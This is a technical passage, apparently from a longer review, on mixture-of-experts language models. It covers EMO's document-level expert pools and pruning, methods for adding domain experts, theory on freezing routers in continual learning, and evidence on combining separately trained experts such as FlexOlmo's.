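Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo need people to divide the data into subjects beforehand. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, instead let the groups form during training, using only the fact that the tokens of a document usually concern the same subject. Their rule restricts each document to a pool of experts:

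1. The router calculates its usual probabilities for every token in the document.
2. The program averages them over the document and keeps the d experts with the highest averages.
3. It sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one.
4. Each token then chooses its experts from this pool.

Suppose there are four experts, the pool holds two and each token uses one.

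| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Token 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Experts 2 and 3 form the pool. Token 1 would normally use expert 1, but its probabilities are now 0.75 for expert 2 and 0.25 for expert 3, so it uses expert 2. Over many documents, experts that often share a pool learn to handle the same subjects together.

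Balancing the experts' loads over only a few documents would work against this rule, so the researchers balanced them over a much larger batch. They also chose the pool size at random for each document, from 8 experts to all of them. In a shorter experiment, a model trained only with pools of 32 scored 36.6 on MMLU with 32 experts and 33.6 with the full set. A model trained with random pool sizes scored 37.0 with 32 experts and 38.1 with the full set.

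The main model has 14 billion weights and uses 1 billion per token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and each token uses eight. The baseline is an ordinary mixture of experts with the same design. The researchers trained both from scratch on a trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more while gradually reducing the size of the training updates.

With all its experts, EMO is slightly worse than the ordinary mixture on four of five tests. It scores 63.1 against 63.9 on a group of multiple-choice tests and 12.0 against 13.9 on school mathematics, but it scores higher on MMLU, with 42.8 against 42.4.

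#### Keeping fewer experts

For each subject, the researchers ran some example questions through the model, kept the experts with the highest average router probability and deleted the rest. Five examples were usually enough to choose a good group. The table gives scores averaged over subjects, without further training. The third column is for a model that trained as an ordinary mixture and followed the pool rule only for the last 50 billion tokens.

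| Experts kept per layer | EMO, MMLU | Late pool rule, MMLU | EMO, MMLU-Pro | EMO, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

EMO loses about 1 point when it keeps a quarter of its experts and about 3 when it keeps an eighth. The ordinary mixture loses about 10 and 15 points under the same cuts. On MMLU, a 15-point loss would bring it close to the 25 per cent that guessing gives. A more elaborate way of choosing which experts to keep helped the ordinary mixture when many were kept, but its scores still dropped sharply as the number fell. The difference between the two models therefore comes mainly from how they were trained.

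The researchers also clustered tokens by which experts processed them. The ordinary mixture of experts produced clusters such as prepositions and definite articles, while EMO's clusters included health, news reporting and American politics, even though nobody had labelled the documents by subject.

This specialisation makes small groups less useful for mixed questions. In a shorter experiment, the researchers tested groups of 32 and 8 experts on MMLU's "other" category, which collects subjects that fit nowhere else. These groups did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch, though they had matched or beaten such models on specific subjects.

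Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off groups of experts that handle topics such as gambling or dangerous biology. Their main experiments measure whether a chosen skill survives when the other experts are removed. Switching off a skill instead requires that it disappear when its own experts are removed, and the shared expert and the attention layers might still hold some of it.

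#### Putting a group back

EMO is further from independent development than FlexOlmo, because one team trains the whole model in a single run. But other teams might later be able to improve individual groups of its experts. In a preliminary test, the researchers took out 32 experts, trained them further as a separate model and put them back. The full model did better than before, though not as well as the 32 experts by themselves.

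The router's rows for the other 96 experts could explain part of that gap, because the router can still send those experts tokens that the improved group handles better. This is similar to the problem with the ninth expert, except that tokens now go to the old experts instead of the new ones. Restricting the pool to the improved group would avoid this, but a person or system would first have to recognise the subject.

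### Extending a finished mixture of experts

FlexOlmo starts from a dense model, so there are no earlier routing decisions to preserve. Most large open models are already mixtures of experts, and a company that wants to add its own subject to one faces the problem of the ninth expert. *Bring Your Own Expert! Extending MoE Models with New Domain Expertise* (TNG Technology Consulting, 10 November 2026) proposes extending such models with experts for new domains.

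*Nexus* (2025) builds a mixture from separately trained dense models and, like FlexOlmo, uses numerical summaries of each expert's training data to set up the router. This gives the router's row for a new subject a sensible starting point even if there is little data to train on. Adding an expert for a new domain with limited data gave a relative gain of 18.8 per cent, which would raise a score of 50 to 59.4. Building the first mixture gave a gain of at most 2.1 per cent over the baseline, so the method seems most useful for adding experts later.

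*LEGO* addresses both halves of the problem in the two-token example. It adds experts and trains the router to send tokens from the new subject to them, so the new experts are used. It also keeps the existing experts' weights close to their earlier values. The paper attributes forgetting in these models to the router, because training on a new subject overwrites what the router had learned about the old ones.

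### When the router has to stop learning

*Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) supports this concern. It analyses a mixture of experts that learns a stream of simple linear tasks. In each round, one of N tasks arrives at random, and the router sends it to one of M experts. That expert changes just enough to fit the new data, and the others stay unchanged. The router then updates, using a training objective that favours sending similar tasks to the same expert and spreading the load across experts.

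The paper proves that the experts settle after about M/η rounds, where η is the router's learning rate. Each expert specialises in one task if there are more experts than tasks, or in a group of similar tasks if there are fewer.

The router must then stop updating, or it will gradually stop distinguishing between the experts. Let σ₀ be a small number describing how much the tasks vary. Ignoring constant factors, the theorem gives the difference in score between experts for different tasks, and the router adds random noise of size σ₀^1.25 to each score before choosing an expert. The table uses σ₀ = 0.01.

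| Rounds, as a multiple of M/η | Score difference | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | σ₀^0.75, or 0.032 | 0.0032 |
| 32 | at most σ₀^1.75, or 0.00032 | 0.0032 |

At first, the difference is ten times the noise, so the router reliably picks the right expert. After ten times as many rounds, the noise is at least ten times the difference, and the choice is almost random. Li and colleagues therefore freeze the router once the scores have settled.

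When there are enough experts for every task to have its own, no further forgetting occurs after they settle. If they settle at round T₁, average forgetting at a later round t is

F_t = (T₁ − 1) / (t − 1) × F_{T₁}.

If T₁ is 100, average forgetting falls to a tenth of its earlier value by round 991. A single expert that learns all the tasks never reaches this stage, because each new task pulls it away from the others.

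Extra experts don't help once there are enough for the tasks. T₁, the time the system spends making mistakes, grows in proportion to the number of experts, M, so going from 10 experts to 20 doubles it. In simulations with six tasks in three groups, 20 experts took longer to settle than 10 and did no better. Without the freeze, errors swung up and down instead of approaching zero. Small neural networks trained on photographs showed a similar pattern.

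The theorem assumes that the pool of tasks never changes. A frozen router would send nothing to an expert added later, so freezing it once isn't enough for a model that grows. The result suggests letting the router learn briefly after each addition and then freezing it again, though Li and colleagues didn't study a growing set of experts.

### Language-model routers under continued training

Experiments on language models are more reassuring. In *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues tested whether routers make a model forget more than a dense one when its training moves to new data, and whether the load on the old data stays balanced. Their tests included four mixtures of experts with 2 billion weights, of which 500 million were active per token. Some followed Switch Transformer's design, and others used many small experts, as DeepSeek's models do. They trained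 each model on 600 billion tokens.

The routers proved surprisingly robust with two methods of load balancing, even when the researchers mixed none of the old data into the new. The models also kept their advantage over dense models that used the same amount of computation. According to Thérien and colleagues, continued training could match a mixture retrained from scratch on all the data, with a fraction of the computation.

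This doesn't contradict the theory, because the theory's router handles whole tasks with unrelated answers, whereas a language model's new text still uses mostly familiar words and grammar. Thérien and colleagues also kept the number of experts fixed, so their results don't show that a ninth expert can be added safely.

Routing also depends on how abruptly the training data changes. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) compares an abrupt switch to a new mixture of data with a gradual one. The abrupt switch made the load-balancing penalty jump and changed which experts were busiest. The gradual switch caused no comparable jump, and the experts that had been busy mostly stayed busy. Measuring load balance alone can miss such changes. If two equally loaded experts swap all their tokens, the load remains balanced, but each expert now has to handle material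 that the other had learned.

### Whether separately trained experts combine

FlexOlmo provides the best evidence that separately trained experts can perform better together than any of them does alone. On the MMLU-Pro exam, no separate model scored above 27.0, but the merged model scored 30.9, or 34.0 without router tuning. On nine multiple-choice tests, all seven private experts scored below the public model's 68.7, but the merged model scored 70.8.

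The higher average that Shi and colleagues describe as synergy between the experts could come just from the router choosing well. Suppose half of an exam is mathematics and half is history. One expert gets 40 per cent of the mathematics questions right and 10 per cent of the history questions, and another does the opposite. Each averages 25 per cent. A router that sends every question to the better expert gets 40 per cent without using both experts on any question.

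Blending experts probably helps too. In the smaller test, a system that used another language model to pick one expert for each question averaged at most 40.8, well below FlexOlmo's 46.7. Part of that gap comes from picking the wrong expert rather than from using only one.

None of these experiments tests a combination of subjects that was withheld from training. The final stage of Branch-Train-MiX trains on all the subjects, and EMO trains on all of them from the start. FlexOlmo would suit such a test best, because its private experts never train together. Researchers could train one expert on a language that is new to the public model and another on a programming language, then ask programming questions in the first language. Training each expert alongside the same frozen public model might make the two compatible enough for this to work. But Chen and colleagues' adapters failed on two-step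 questions until both had been trained to combine facts, and FlexOlmo's private experts are trained to work only with the public one.
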